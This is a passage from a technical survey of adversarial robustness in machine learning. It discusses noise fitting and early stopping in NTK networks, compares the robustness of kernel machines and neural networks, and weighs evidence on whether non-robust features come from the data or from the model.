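Most of the fragile patterns in the previous sections help to predict the label. A network that trains for long enough also fits the errors and random noise in real labels, which don't help with prediction. In *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) prove that fitting this noise is enough to make a very wide network vulnerable, and that stopping training at the right time prevents this.

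They study regression, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class. Each of the $n$ training inputs $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. Its label is $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\xi_i$, where $f^*$ is the true function and $\xi_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The adversarial risk of a trained predictor $\hat f$ is

$$R_r(\hat f)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\big(\hat f(x')-f^*(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

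averaged over training sets and new inputs $x$. The attacker may move $x$ by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$, and the error compares the prediction at the new position with the true value at the old one. With $r=0$, this is the ordinary risk.

### Smooth functions and the ReLU kernel

How well any method can do depends on how smooth $f^*$ is. Hou and colleagues assume that it belongs to a Sobolev space, a set of functions whose derivatives up to some order $s$ are not too large on average. In one dimension with $s=1$, the size of a function in this sense is

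$$\|f\|^2=\int f(x)^2\,dx+\int f'(x)^2\,dx.$$

A limit on this norm allows kinks but rules out tall, narrow spikes. A spike of height 1 and width $q$ has a slope of about $1/q$ over a distance of about $q$, so it adds roughly $1/q$ to the squared norm. For other values of $s$, including fractions, the definition splits a function into waves and weights each wave of frequency $\omega$ by $(1+|\omega|^2)^s$, so a larger $s$ penalises rapid waves more heavily.

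Each kernel defines a norm, and kernel regression chooses the function with the smallest norm among those that fit the labels. For the ReLU NTK, this norm matches the Sobolev norm with $s=(d+1)/2$, up to constant factors. The match comes from the kink in the ReLU function, which makes the kernel fall in proportion to the distance between two nearby inputs. The simpler kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|}$ falls in the same way, and its Fourier transform is proportional to $(1+|\omega|^2)^{-(d+1)/2}$. Its norm weights each frequency by the reciprocal of this transform, which gives the Sobolev weight. In one dimension $s=1$, so a very wide ReLU network trained to the end fits the labels with a curve whose Sobolev norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

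### The best achievable rate

Suppose that the Sobolev norm of $f^*$ is below a fixed limit. Hou and colleagues prove that the lowest adversarial risk any method can guarantee is, up to constants,

$$r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}.$$

The term with $n$ is the usual error from learning from noisy examples. It shrinks as the training set grows, quickly if the function is smooth and slowly if the inputs have many dimensions. The term with $r$ is the error from the attack, and more data cannot reduce it. Even a perfect copy of $f^*$ has this error, because $f^*$ differs between $x$ and $x'$. If its slope is 1, moving the input by $r$ changes the output by $r$ and gives a squared error of $r^2$. Functions with $s$ below 1 can change more abruptly, so the exponent drops to $2s$.

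With $d=1$, $s=1$ and 1,000 examples, learning from a finite sample adds 0.01 to the adversarial risk, ignoring constants. An attack with $r=0.1$ adds another 0.01, so collecting many more examples could at best halve the risk.

### Early stopping as a filter

A wide ReLU network attains this rate if it stops training at time $t^*=n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$, provided that $s$ is greater than $d/2$. Hou and colleagues use the closed-form prediction from the background section with a learning rate of $1/n$. By time $t$, the network has fitted a share $1-e^{-\lambda_i t/n}$ of the labels' component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Stopping at time $t$ therefore acts much like ridge regression with a penalty of $1/t$:

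| Eigenvalue divided by $n$ | Share fitted at $t=100$ | Share fitted by ridge regression, penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 1% |

The noise in different labels is independent, so on average it is equally large along every eigenvector. A smooth $f^*$ lies mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. A network that stops at $t^*$ has fitted most of $f^*$ and little of the noise. Its norm also stays bounded on average, which rules out tall, narrow spikes and so limits how much an attacker can change the output by slightly perturbing the input.

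The stopping time depends on $s$, which nobody knows for real data. Hou and colleagues give a way to choose a ridge penalty without knowing $s$, though this adds some logarithmic factors. Their method applies to a modified form of ridge regression, not to the network's stopping time.

### Spikes at noisy training points

A network trained to convergence fits every training label exactly, so its output at training input $x_i$ is $f^*(x_i)+\xi_i$, where $f^*$ is the target function and $\xi_i$ is the label noise. An attacker who can move a new input onto $x_i$ can make the network output this noisy label. If several training inputs are within reach, the attacker can choose the one with the worst noise.

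The number of training inputs in reach is roughly proportional to $nr^d$. The largest of $k$ Gaussian noise values grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$, so its square grows like $\log k$. Hou and colleagues prove that if $nr^d$ grows without limit, the adversarial risk of the fully trained network $\hat f_\infty$ eventually satisfies

$$R_r(\hat f_\infty)\ge D\log(nr^d),$$

where $D$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $n$ or $r$.

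For example, with 1,000 inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $r=0.05$, an attacker can usually reach 100 of them. The largest of 100 noise values is about $2.5\sigma$ on average. With 100,000 inputs, the attacker can reach 10,000, and the largest noise value is about $3.9\sigma$ on average. More data therefore makes the network less robust. Peng and Yang (2026) call this the curse of sample size in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. They point out that with enough data, always predicting 0 would be safer, because its adversarial risk stays bounded.

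The proof of this lower bound assumes only that the network fits every label, so it does not depend on the kernel. Peng and Yang extend the bound to every method whose predictions on the training inputs are within $\delta$ of the labels. If $\delta$ is at least a certain multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, this requirement does not affect the best achievable rate. If $\delta$ stays fixed as the training set grows, the risk rises as in the bound above, whatever the architecture.

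Fitting the labels exactly takes infinitely long, but Hou and colleagues show that the same bound holds once $t$ exceeds $n^{1+6/d}$. The slowest component to learn has an eigenvalue proportional to the smallest distance between any two training inputs, since fitting two nearly identical inputs with different noise requires a very steep function. (The published proof drops a factor of one over this eigenvalue, but the exponential decay outweighs it unless two inputs almost coincide, which is rare.) With 100 inputs in one dimension and $s=1$, the recommended stopping time is about 22, and the theorem applies only after $10^{14}$. The theorem does not show when the network loses its robustness between these times.

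A simulation by Peng and Yang shows that a small change to a function can make it vulnerable. They drew 80 inputs between $-2$ and 2, with $f^*(x)=x^3-x$ and a noise variance of 0.5, and compared several methods. The table gives median risks over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Fit to the training labels | Ordinary risk | Adversarial risk, $r=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Loose | 0.072 | 0.158 |
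| Local polynomial, altered only at the training inputs | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| ReLU network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The functions in the top two rows differ only at 80 isolated points. A random test input never lands on one of them, so the ordinary risk is the same, but the adversarial risk triples. The singular kernel weights nearby training points so heavily that its curve passes through every training point. In a similar test with another function and $r=0.1$, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 inputs lowered the local polynomial's adversarial risk from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular kernel's from 1.233 to 2.246.

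### Overfitting that does no harm until someone attacks

Fitting noise with the ReLU NTK also hurts ordinary accuracy. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller et al., 2023) proves that, in fixed dimension, the ordinary risk of a ReLU NTK network that overfits noisy labels does not fall to zero, however much data it has. The function is too smooth, so each noisy label distorts predictions in a wide area around it.

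Their remedy is to make the spikes narrower. They add to a smooth kernel $\tilde K$ a small multiple $\rho$ of a very narrow kernel $\check K$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and almost 0 for any two different training inputs. The Gram matrix is then almost exactly $\tilde K(X,X)+\rho I$, and the prediction is

$$\hat f(x)=\tilde K(x,X)^\top c+\rho\,\check K(x,X)^\top c,\qquad c=\big(\tilde K(X,X)+\rho I\big)^{-1}Y.$$

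The term with $\tilde K$ is ordinary ridge regression. The term with $\check K$ is almost zero except near the training inputs. At $x_i$ it equals $\rho c_i$, which is exactly ridge regression's error there. The sum therefore fits every label but has nearly the same ordinary risk as ridge regression.

Hou and colleagues show that this kind of predictor is still not robust. They use the NTK as the smooth kernel, with $\rho=n^{-1/5}$ and a spike width of $n^{-3/d}$. For 100 inputs in one dimension, each spike is about a millionth wide, so a random test input almost never lands on one. An attacker can deliberately move an input onto a spike, and the adversarial risk grows at least as fast as $\log(nr^d)$, as before.

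Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar gap between ordinary and adversarial risk for linear regression in many dimensions. A linear predictor has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot have local spikes. It fits the noise using many directions in which the data vary only slightly. Let $T$ be the total variance in these directions. Along them, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and each has a squared length of about $T$, so fitting the noise $\xi_i$ adds a vector of squared length about $\xi_i^2/T$ to the weights. Over all $n$ inputs, the added weights have a squared length of about $n\sigma^2/T$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A new input is nearly perpendicular to the added weights, so they hardly change its prediction, but an attacker can change the prediction by moving the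 input along them.

For example, with 100 training inputs, noise with $\sigma=1$, and a million directions with a variance of 0.00001 each, $T=10$ and the added weights have a squared length of 10. An ordinary input has a length of about 3.2 in these directions, and the fitted noise shifts its prediction by only about 0.01, but an attack of length 0.3 shifts it by 0.95.

Hao and Zhang also show that without noise, the fitted weights are a projection of the true weights, so their norm is no larger and the predictor stays robust. A ridge penalty does not fully solve the problem in their setting. Under some further conditions, any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the ordinary risk many times larger than with no penalty, although the ordinary risk may still fall to zero, but more slowly.

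Hao and Zhang extend the result to a two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime. Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions about the true function are so strict that they effectively turn the NTK into a linear model. The theorem also requires more input dimensions than training examples, and a true function that the linearised network can reach by moving its weights a fixed distance from their random start. With Hao and Zhang's scaling of the network, the typical value of such a function shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, while the noise stays the same size. A predictor that always outputs 0 would then have vanishing ordinary risk too. The theorem shows that low ordinary risk does not protect against an attack, but it is poor evidence about networks that have learned something. Hou and colleagues avoid these assumptions by keeping the dimension fixed.

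### Risk over the course of training

Hou and colleagues computed the exact NTK predictions over time on three data sets and measured the risk for $r=0$, 0.02 and 0.05. The first data set had a single input variable, with $f^*(x)=\sin(2\pi x)$. The second had five variables, and $f^*$ was a sine of their average. Both had noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The third was a standard set of medical records for predicting, from ten measurements such as age and blood pressure, how far a patient's diabetes will progress.

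On all three data sets the adversarial risk fell at first and later rose. It rose steeply in one dimension and levelled off at a high value on the other two. Only the one-dimensional curve is good evidence for Hou and colleagues' lower bound, though they see all three as confirmation. With 400 examples and $r=0.05$, an attacker can reach about 40 training inputs in one dimension and on average fewer than 0.001 in five. The late rise in five dimensions must therefore come mainly from distortions between the training inputs, which also raise the ordinary risk.

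When an actual ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units was trained on ten one-dimensional examples, its adversarial risk fell and then rose in the same way. The learned function was smooth and close to $f^*$ at the best stopping time, but had sharp peaks at the noisy training points by the end of training. A further test with the exact NTK used a defence that computes predictions on randomly shifted copies of the input, discards extreme values, and averages the rest. This kept the risk stable in one dimension but performed poorly on the five-dimensional and diabetes data.

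Peng and Yang found a similar pattern with an ordinary network on real data. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of 300 cars from weight and horsepower. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the test error without attacks rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under attacks with $r=0.1$ rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack was lowest at epoch 20, and the error without attacks was lowest at epoch 30. This gap is consistent with the theorem of Hou and colleagues, in which one stopping time suits both kinds of risk, because the theorem ignores constant factors. When the network used all seven predictors instead of two, the error under attack grew less.

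### Label noise and non-robust features

A spike that fits label noise is fragile, but it is not a non-robust feature, because it is not useful in the sense defined in the background section. It is almost zero on nearly all new inputs, and on the rest its sign depends on the noise in one training label.

The definition must be applied to each part of a predictor separately to keep the two causes apart. As a whole, the spiky predictor of Haas and colleagues could pass for a useful non-robust feature, because it is useful and an attack can ruin its predictions. It is an example of the mixed features in Goh's objection to the definition. To separate the spikes from the smooth part, Haas and colleagues added a tiny, rapid sine wave to the ReLU function, trained a network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points, and then removed the sine wave without changing the weights. The spikes disappeared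 and the smooth prediction remained.

The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and the fragile kernel features of Tsilivis and Kempe are evidence for non-robust features rather than spikes, because in both cases the fragile patterns predicted the labels of new images. The overfitting results in this section concern noise, as does the lower bound that Bombari and colleagues proved for random-feature models. But Hou and colleagues cite work by Konstantin Donhauser and colleagues in which overfitted high-dimensional regressions were vulnerable even without noise.

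If a network becomes less robust during training, it is probably learning useful but fragile patterns if its ordinary accuracy is improving, and fitting noise if that accuracy is flat or falling. By this test, most of the loss of robustness in the fuel-economy experiment came from fitting noise, because it happened after the ordinary error had started to rise. The loss in the ten epochs before that is better explained by fragile patterns.

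In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of them. When they added wrong labels to the training data, networks that fitted every label became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But they report that removing the wrong labels does not make a network robust, so wrong labels can explain only part of the vulnerability of image classifiers.

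The theorems of Hou and colleagues do not determine how large that part is, because they concern regression, where one noisy label can be wrong by any amount, and assume a fixed dimension and training inputs spread over the whole cube. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove a similar result for classification. They show that with enough randomly mislabelled data, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least 25%. They estimate that for MNIST and a budget of 0.2 per pixel, the guarantee requires about $10^{784}$ images. They also show that this requirement cannot be much weaker in general, because for some data a robust classifier can fit a number of noisy labels that grows exponentially with the dimension.

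Even so, wrong labels made real networks more vulnerable with only 50,000 MNIST images. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that each wrong label affects a larger region than fitting it requires. They also found that mistakes by human labellers did less harm than random errors at the same rate, so experiments with random errors probably overstate the effect of the mistakes already present in image datasets.

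## Kernel machines compared with neural networks under attack

Many of the proofs in the previous sections show that kernel-like models can be fragile. In experiments, though, some kernel machines withstand larger perturbations than neural networks trained on the same images. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared the two families on five image datasets. Instead of the neural tangent kernel, they used two older kernels:

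$$K_{\text{Laplacian}}(x,z)=e^{-\|x-z\|/\sigma},\qquad K_{\text{Gaussian}}(x,z)=e^{-\|x-z\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

The length scale $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With the Laplacian kernel, the similarity between two images is 0.37 at distance $\sigma$ and 0.14 at distance $2\sigma$.

### Models and attacks

Yadav and colleagues trained kernel machines with ridge regression, with logistic regression (which minimises the cross-entropy loss) and as support vector machines. In a support vector machine, a training image adds nothing to the loss once it is classified correctly by a wide enough margin. The neural networks were fully connected networks, LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger one). For each type of model, they chose the settings with the highest clean accuracy on validation images, not the highest robustness.

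The main attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker can compute the model's gradients. One was PGD with 100 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. The other was AutoPGD, which is part of the AutoAttack suite and adjusts its step size automatically. Yadav and colleagues report the lower of the two accuracies.

A model can look robust merely because its gradients mislead the attack. To check for this, they also ran a black-box attack called SPSA, which needs only the model's outputs. SPSA draws a random sign for every pixel, collects the signs in a vector $\Delta$, and estimates the gradient of the loss $L$ as

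$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+\alpha\Delta,y)-L(x-\alpha\Delta,y)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step. It averages this over 16 or 32 draws. If SPSA fools a model more often than PGD does, the model's gradients must be misleading.

SPSA was weaker than PGD against every model except one type of random-feature model. But it was so much weaker that it could have revealed only severe problems. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, Laplacian ridge regression kept 61.4% accuracy under SPSA at a budget of 40/255 and only 13.5% under PGD.

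### Small greyscale images

The table gives accuracies under PGD on Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST. None of these models had adversarial training.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 13.5% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |
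| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0% | 69.1% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6% | 50.7% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| LeNet-5 | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.1% |

On Fashion-MNIST, the kernel machines were far more robust than the networks. On KMNIST, both convolutional networks did better than every kernel machine in the table at a budget of 8/255, and most of the kernel machines overtook them only at larger budgets. Yadav and colleagues' description of kernel machines as consistently more robust than networks with standard training is therefore too strong for small budgets.

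Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at a perturbation budget of 40/255. At that budget, an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0%, an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%, and Gaussian ridge regression 12.5%.

This comparison favors the kernel machine, because the two networks were trained against perturbations of up to only 16/255, while the attack used 40/255, 2.5 times as much. The MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, trained against perturbations of up to 0.3, stayed accurate under attacks of that size, which is almost twice 40/255. KMNIST is a harder task, but a network trained against larger perturbations would probably have kept much more than 28% accuracy.

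The 73.4% is also unusually high for a kernel machine, since all those in the table were below 14%. The published black-box figures for Gaussian logistic regression cover Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, but not KMNIST. Some numbers in the comparison are also inconsistent. For the Gaussian support vector machine, the main text has 16.2% and the appendix has 3.9%.

Yadav and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled each model on several hundred test images from each dataset. For the median KMNIST image, logistic regression withstood a perturbation nearly twice as large as the adversarially trained networks did. Its advantage is therefore not specific to the 40/255 budget, although the result still depends on the budget used to train the networks.

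Logistic regression loses some clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel it reached 87.0% on Fashion-MNIST and 97.5% on QMNIST, compared with 90.5% and 98.9% for LeNet. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy to a similar level, with the adversarially trained fully connected network scoring between 87.0% and 88.2% on Fashion-MNIST. On KMNIST, logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models.

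Yadav and colleagues also developed an approximate form of adversarial training for kernel machines. For two classes, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i\big(f(x_i)\big)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training image $i$ and $\|f\|$ is the kernel's norm. The middle term is the most that an attacker can change the output, to first order, by moving each pixel by $\epsilon$. On KMNIST, a version for ten classes had 88.4% clean accuracy and kept 82.4% at a budget of 20/255. Training took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for the ordinary kernel machine.

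### Colour photographs

The advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where Yadav and colleagues tested only five pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes versus frogs. Kernel machines were more robust than fully connected networks on four of the five pairs, by at most four percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines against perturbations of limited Euclidean length, and more robust when the limit was on the change to each pixel. On SVHN, Laplacian ridge regression only matched the fully connected network.

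These datasets matter more for explaining the origin of adversarial examples because Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10 in their relabelling experiments. The large advantages on images of clothing and characters may not carry over to photographs.

### Recursive feature machines

An ordinary kernel machine compares images in a fixed way, whereas a neural network learns which patterns to compare. A recursive feature machine adds this kind of learning to a kernel. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the method. It replaces the ordinary distance between images with

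$$\|x-z\|_M=\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M\,(x-z)},$$

where the feature matrix $M$ determines how much each direction counts. Training has four steps:

1. Set $M$ to the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary distance.
2. Train a kernel machine $f$ with the current distance.
3. Replace $M$ with the average gradient outer product of $f$ over the training inputs:
$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$
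4. Return to step 2, for a chosen number of rounds.

For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top Mv$ is the average squared slope of the prediction along $v$. The next kernel therefore stretches the directions in which small input changes alter the prediction most. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* describes a common variant that takes the square root of the matrix in step 3, which makes the stretching less extreme.

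In the background section's example with the numbers A and B, the most accurate rule was the sign of $2.2A+250B$. If the first kernel machine learns the function $2.2A+250B$, its gradient is $(2.2,\,250)$ everywhere, so the new distance between two inputs is $|2.2\,\Delta A+250\,\Delta B|$, where $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the differences between them. The distance between two inputs that differ only in the sign of A grows from 2 to 4.4, and the distance between two that differ only by 0.1 in B grows from 0.1 to 25. The method amplifies B, the fragile feature, because B predicts the label well and the learned function is steep along it.

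Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that neural networks learn features in a similar way. They found that for a layer with weights $W$ in a trained network, $W^\top W$ is roughly proportional to the layer's average gradient outer product. Across 121 tabular data tasks, the median correlation between the two was above 0.85. They proved the relation only in special cases.

They also showed that this kind of learning reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not it is relevant. They added a small star to pictures of planes and trucks, and the star's colour indicated the class. A recursive feature machine learned to rely on the star, and its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%. A bright or dark star is hard to erase with a small perturbation, so a predictive direction is not necessarily fragile.

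On images, Yadav and colleagues found that more rounds of feature learning made Laplacian machines less robust. On KMNIST and QMNIST, ordinary ridge regression was more robust than the recursive feature machine, while on Fashion-MNIST the two were close. The effect is clearest in their figures for a Gaussian kernel on SVHN:

| Budget | Before feature learning | After feature learning |
|---|---|---|
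| 0 (clean accuracy) | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Feature learning raised clean accuracy by 20 points but lowered adversarial accuracy by 10 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255. One would expect this if many of the newly learned directions were useful but non-robust.

The evidence for that reading is indirect. Tsilivis and Kempe measured individual kernel features, but Yadav and colleagues only attacked whole classifiers. The overall size of $M$ could also explain the result. Multiplying $M$ by four has the same effect as halving the length scale, and the length scale affects robustness on its own. Keeping the size of $M$ fixed from round to round would separate the two explanations.

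Results on tabular data are mixed, but they show that learning predictive directions does not always make a model more brittle. Yadav and colleagues used an attack designed to keep the altered records valid, with a budget of 0.01. On phishing-website records, feature learning raised clean accuracy from 92.6% to 95.2% and robust accuracy from 31.1% to 63.5%. On census records, it raised clean accuracy from 72.4% to 80.8% but lowered robust accuracy from 51.2% to 38.0%. The robust figures cover only the altered records that passed the validity check, so they may not describe the same records for each model.

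The starting matrix also matters. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) started from the covariance matrix of the data instead of the identity, to make the model's gradients point along the training inputs. On a collection of tabular tasks, PGD then fooled the models on 68.3% of the inputs they had classified correctly, down from 71.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%. The Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues suggests another reason this could help. The covariance matrix gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary, and an attacker can exploit those directions with small perturbations.

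### Smoothness and length scale

The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels are the rough and smooth ends of a range. Yadav and colleagues varied the kernel's smoothness in ridge regression while keeping the length scale and penalty fixed. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but there was no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. Yadav and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yi Han and Benjamin Rubinstein in which less smooth kernels also made support vector machines much more robust.

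With the Laplacian kernel, a shorter length scale generally lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy under strong attacks. The Gaussian kernel had no such simple pattern. A short length scale can help because, in the extreme case where $\sigma$ is tiny, the kernel value between any two training images is close to zero and the prediction depends almost entirely on the nearest training image. Suppose the nearest image of the correct class is at distance 5 and the nearest image of any other class is at distance 7. A perturbation of length $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so changing the prediction requires a length of at least 1. In a 784-pixel image, a perturbation that long changes some pixel by at least $1/28$, or about 9/255.

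The low robustness of smooth kernels seems to conflict with the strong result for Gaussian logistic regression. The results may differ because of how thoroughly each model fits its training data. The eigenvalues of a smooth kernel fall quickly, and ridge regression with a small penalty fits many components with small eigenvalues. Yadav and colleagues trained logistic regression gradually, so the model learned those components last. If training ended before the model had learned them, the model would be less accurate and more robust, as they observed. They did not test this explanation.

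### Misleading gradients in random-feature models

Yadav and colleagues also tested random-feature models that approximate the two kernels. For the Gaussian kernel, robustness rose steadily with the number of random features. With 50,000 features, the model kept 42.9% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST at a perturbation budget of 8/255, more than LeNet did.

The Laplacian version only appeared robust. On KMNIST, its accuracy at 8/255 was 84.6% under PGD but 30.1% under SPSA, and at 20/255 it was 81.1% and 8.6%. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of the random weights. Each feature is a wave across the space of images whose frequency is set by its random weights, and the Laplacian kernel requires a distribution that occasionally produces huge frequencies.

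A small, rapid wave in a function can mislead an attacker who follows the slope. For example, $t+0.01\sin(1000t)$ rises steadily apart from a tiny ripple, but its slope swings between $-9$ and 11, so an attacker who follows the slope at one point will often step in the wrong direction. SPSA instead estimates the slope by comparing the function's values at two points. If the points are 0.2 apart, the estimate is between 0.9 and 1.1, which is close to the overall trend.

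### Proofs that kernel-like models are fragile

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) proved that adding random features can make a model less robust. In their setting, the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, and the label is a linear function of the input plus noise. The model has $N$ random ReLU features, $n$ training examples and $d$ input dimensions, and all three grow in proportion. Adversarial training fits the output weights against perturbations of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$. Hassani and Javanmard derived an exact formula for the resulting adversarial risk.

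Without an attacker, the risk is lowest with infinitely many features. With three examples per dimension, no noise and an attack budget of up to 0.5, the risk is lowest at a finite number of features above $n$ and rises after that. With a budget of 1 or more, the trained model always does worse than predicting zero. This is not due to over-parameterisation alone, because an attacker with that budget can change even the true function's output by as much as the labels typically vary, so the true function does no better than predicting zero either.

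Yadav and colleagues say their results cast doubt on whether this theorem holds in practice, and they suspect the problem is its assumption of equal variance in every direction. That assumption could matter, because photographs and characters vary much more in some directions than in others. More basically, the theorem is about adversarial training, while Yadav and colleagues used standard training for their random-feature models, so both results could be correct. Hassani and Javanmard also measured squared error, which can rise without any change in classification accuracy.

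The number of features is a less likely explanation. Yadav and colleagues used 10,000 to 60,000 features on datasets with 60,000 training images, so their models had at most about one feature per image. But extra features can raise the risk in that range too. Hassani and Javanmard plot a case with 100 examples per dimension and a budget of 0.1 in which the risk rises over the whole range. The image datasets have a similar ratio of examples to dimensions, with about 77 training images per pixel.

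Other proofs rely on causes that are weak or absent in these experiments. Bombari and colleagues' lower bound for random features comes from fitting noisy labels exactly, but these datasets have fairly clean labels and a ridge penalty prevents an exact fit. Wang and colleagues' proof depends on the large random function that a lazy network computes before training, which a kernel machine does not have.

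The fragility that Tsilivis and Kempe found in kernels is harder to reconcile with the new results, because the tangent kernel of a ReLU network is about as rough as the Laplacian kernel. The task may account for much of the difference. Tsilivis and Kempe attacked MNIST models with a budget of 0.3, almost twice the 40/255 at which most kernel machines had already failed on KMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the kernel machines were hardly more robust than ordinary networks. The tangent kernel also has no length scale to tune. Yadav and colleagues did not test it, so nobody knows how it would perform against the same attacks.

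## Tests of whether non-robust features belong to the data or to the model

Kernels of different architectures gave similar features for the same photographs, which suggests that much of what makes a feature fragile comes from the data. But most of those kernels were closely related. If non-robust features are patterns in the data, very different learners should also find them, whereas features that come from one network or one way of training should disappear when the network or the training changes.

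The definition of a non-robust feature cannot settle whether these features belong to the data or to the model, because it allows any function to be a feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that every robust feature has a fragile counterpart that agrees with it on all real data. In the example with the numbers A and B, A is always exactly 1 or $-1$. A function that outputs A when A is exactly 1 or $-1$, and $-A$ otherwise, predicts the label 90% of the time, but an attacker can reverse it by moving A from 1 to 0.99. This function is useful and non-robust by definition, although A is not fragile. A better test is to look at the functions that trained networks use.

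Engstrom and colleagues distinguish two ways an attack can succeed. It can reverse a pattern that helps classify new photographs, or it can exploit a bug, an oddity of the trained network that is no help in classifying them. They show with relabelling experiments that the first happens, but do not claim that the second never does.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran found a way to produce bugs on demand. The attack targets a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and uses ten more ResNet-18s that started from different random weights. An ordinary targeted attack changes an image $x$ to lower the loss of the attacked network $f$ on a wrong class $t$. Nakkiran's attack lowers

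$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and the $f_i$ are the ten other networks. The second term is small only if those networks still classify the image correctly, so the attack avoids changes that would fool them as well.

Nakkiran tested the resulting images on a freshly trained network, then repeated the fixed-target relabelling experiment with them. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images, measured against the original labels and against labels shifted by one class.

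| Attack and budget | Fooled the target | Fooled a new network | Original labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack nearly always fooled its target and almost never fooled the new network. It must therefore exploit something peculiar to the target.

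The relabelling result is weaker evidence. A network can fit the fixed-target labels from visible content alone, and Nakkiran's second term makes this easier because it favours changes that strengthen the evidence for the true class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* includes a better test with random targets, where visible content does not help. A network trained on Nakkiran-style perturbations reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary images, close to chance, while one trained on ordinary perturbations reached 62.0%. Nakkiran-style perturbations therefore contain almost nothing that a new network can use on ordinary images.

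Engstrom and colleagues accept that these adversarial examples are bugs, but reply that their argument only requires some adversarial examples to use useful features, since removing every bug would still leave those examples. Their fixed-target network relied more on the perturbations than on visible content, but this does not always happen. With ordinary PGD and the per-pixel budget, Nakkiran's network matched the shifted labels more often than the original ones. Still, its 23.7% on the original labels is well above what a network using only visible content would score.

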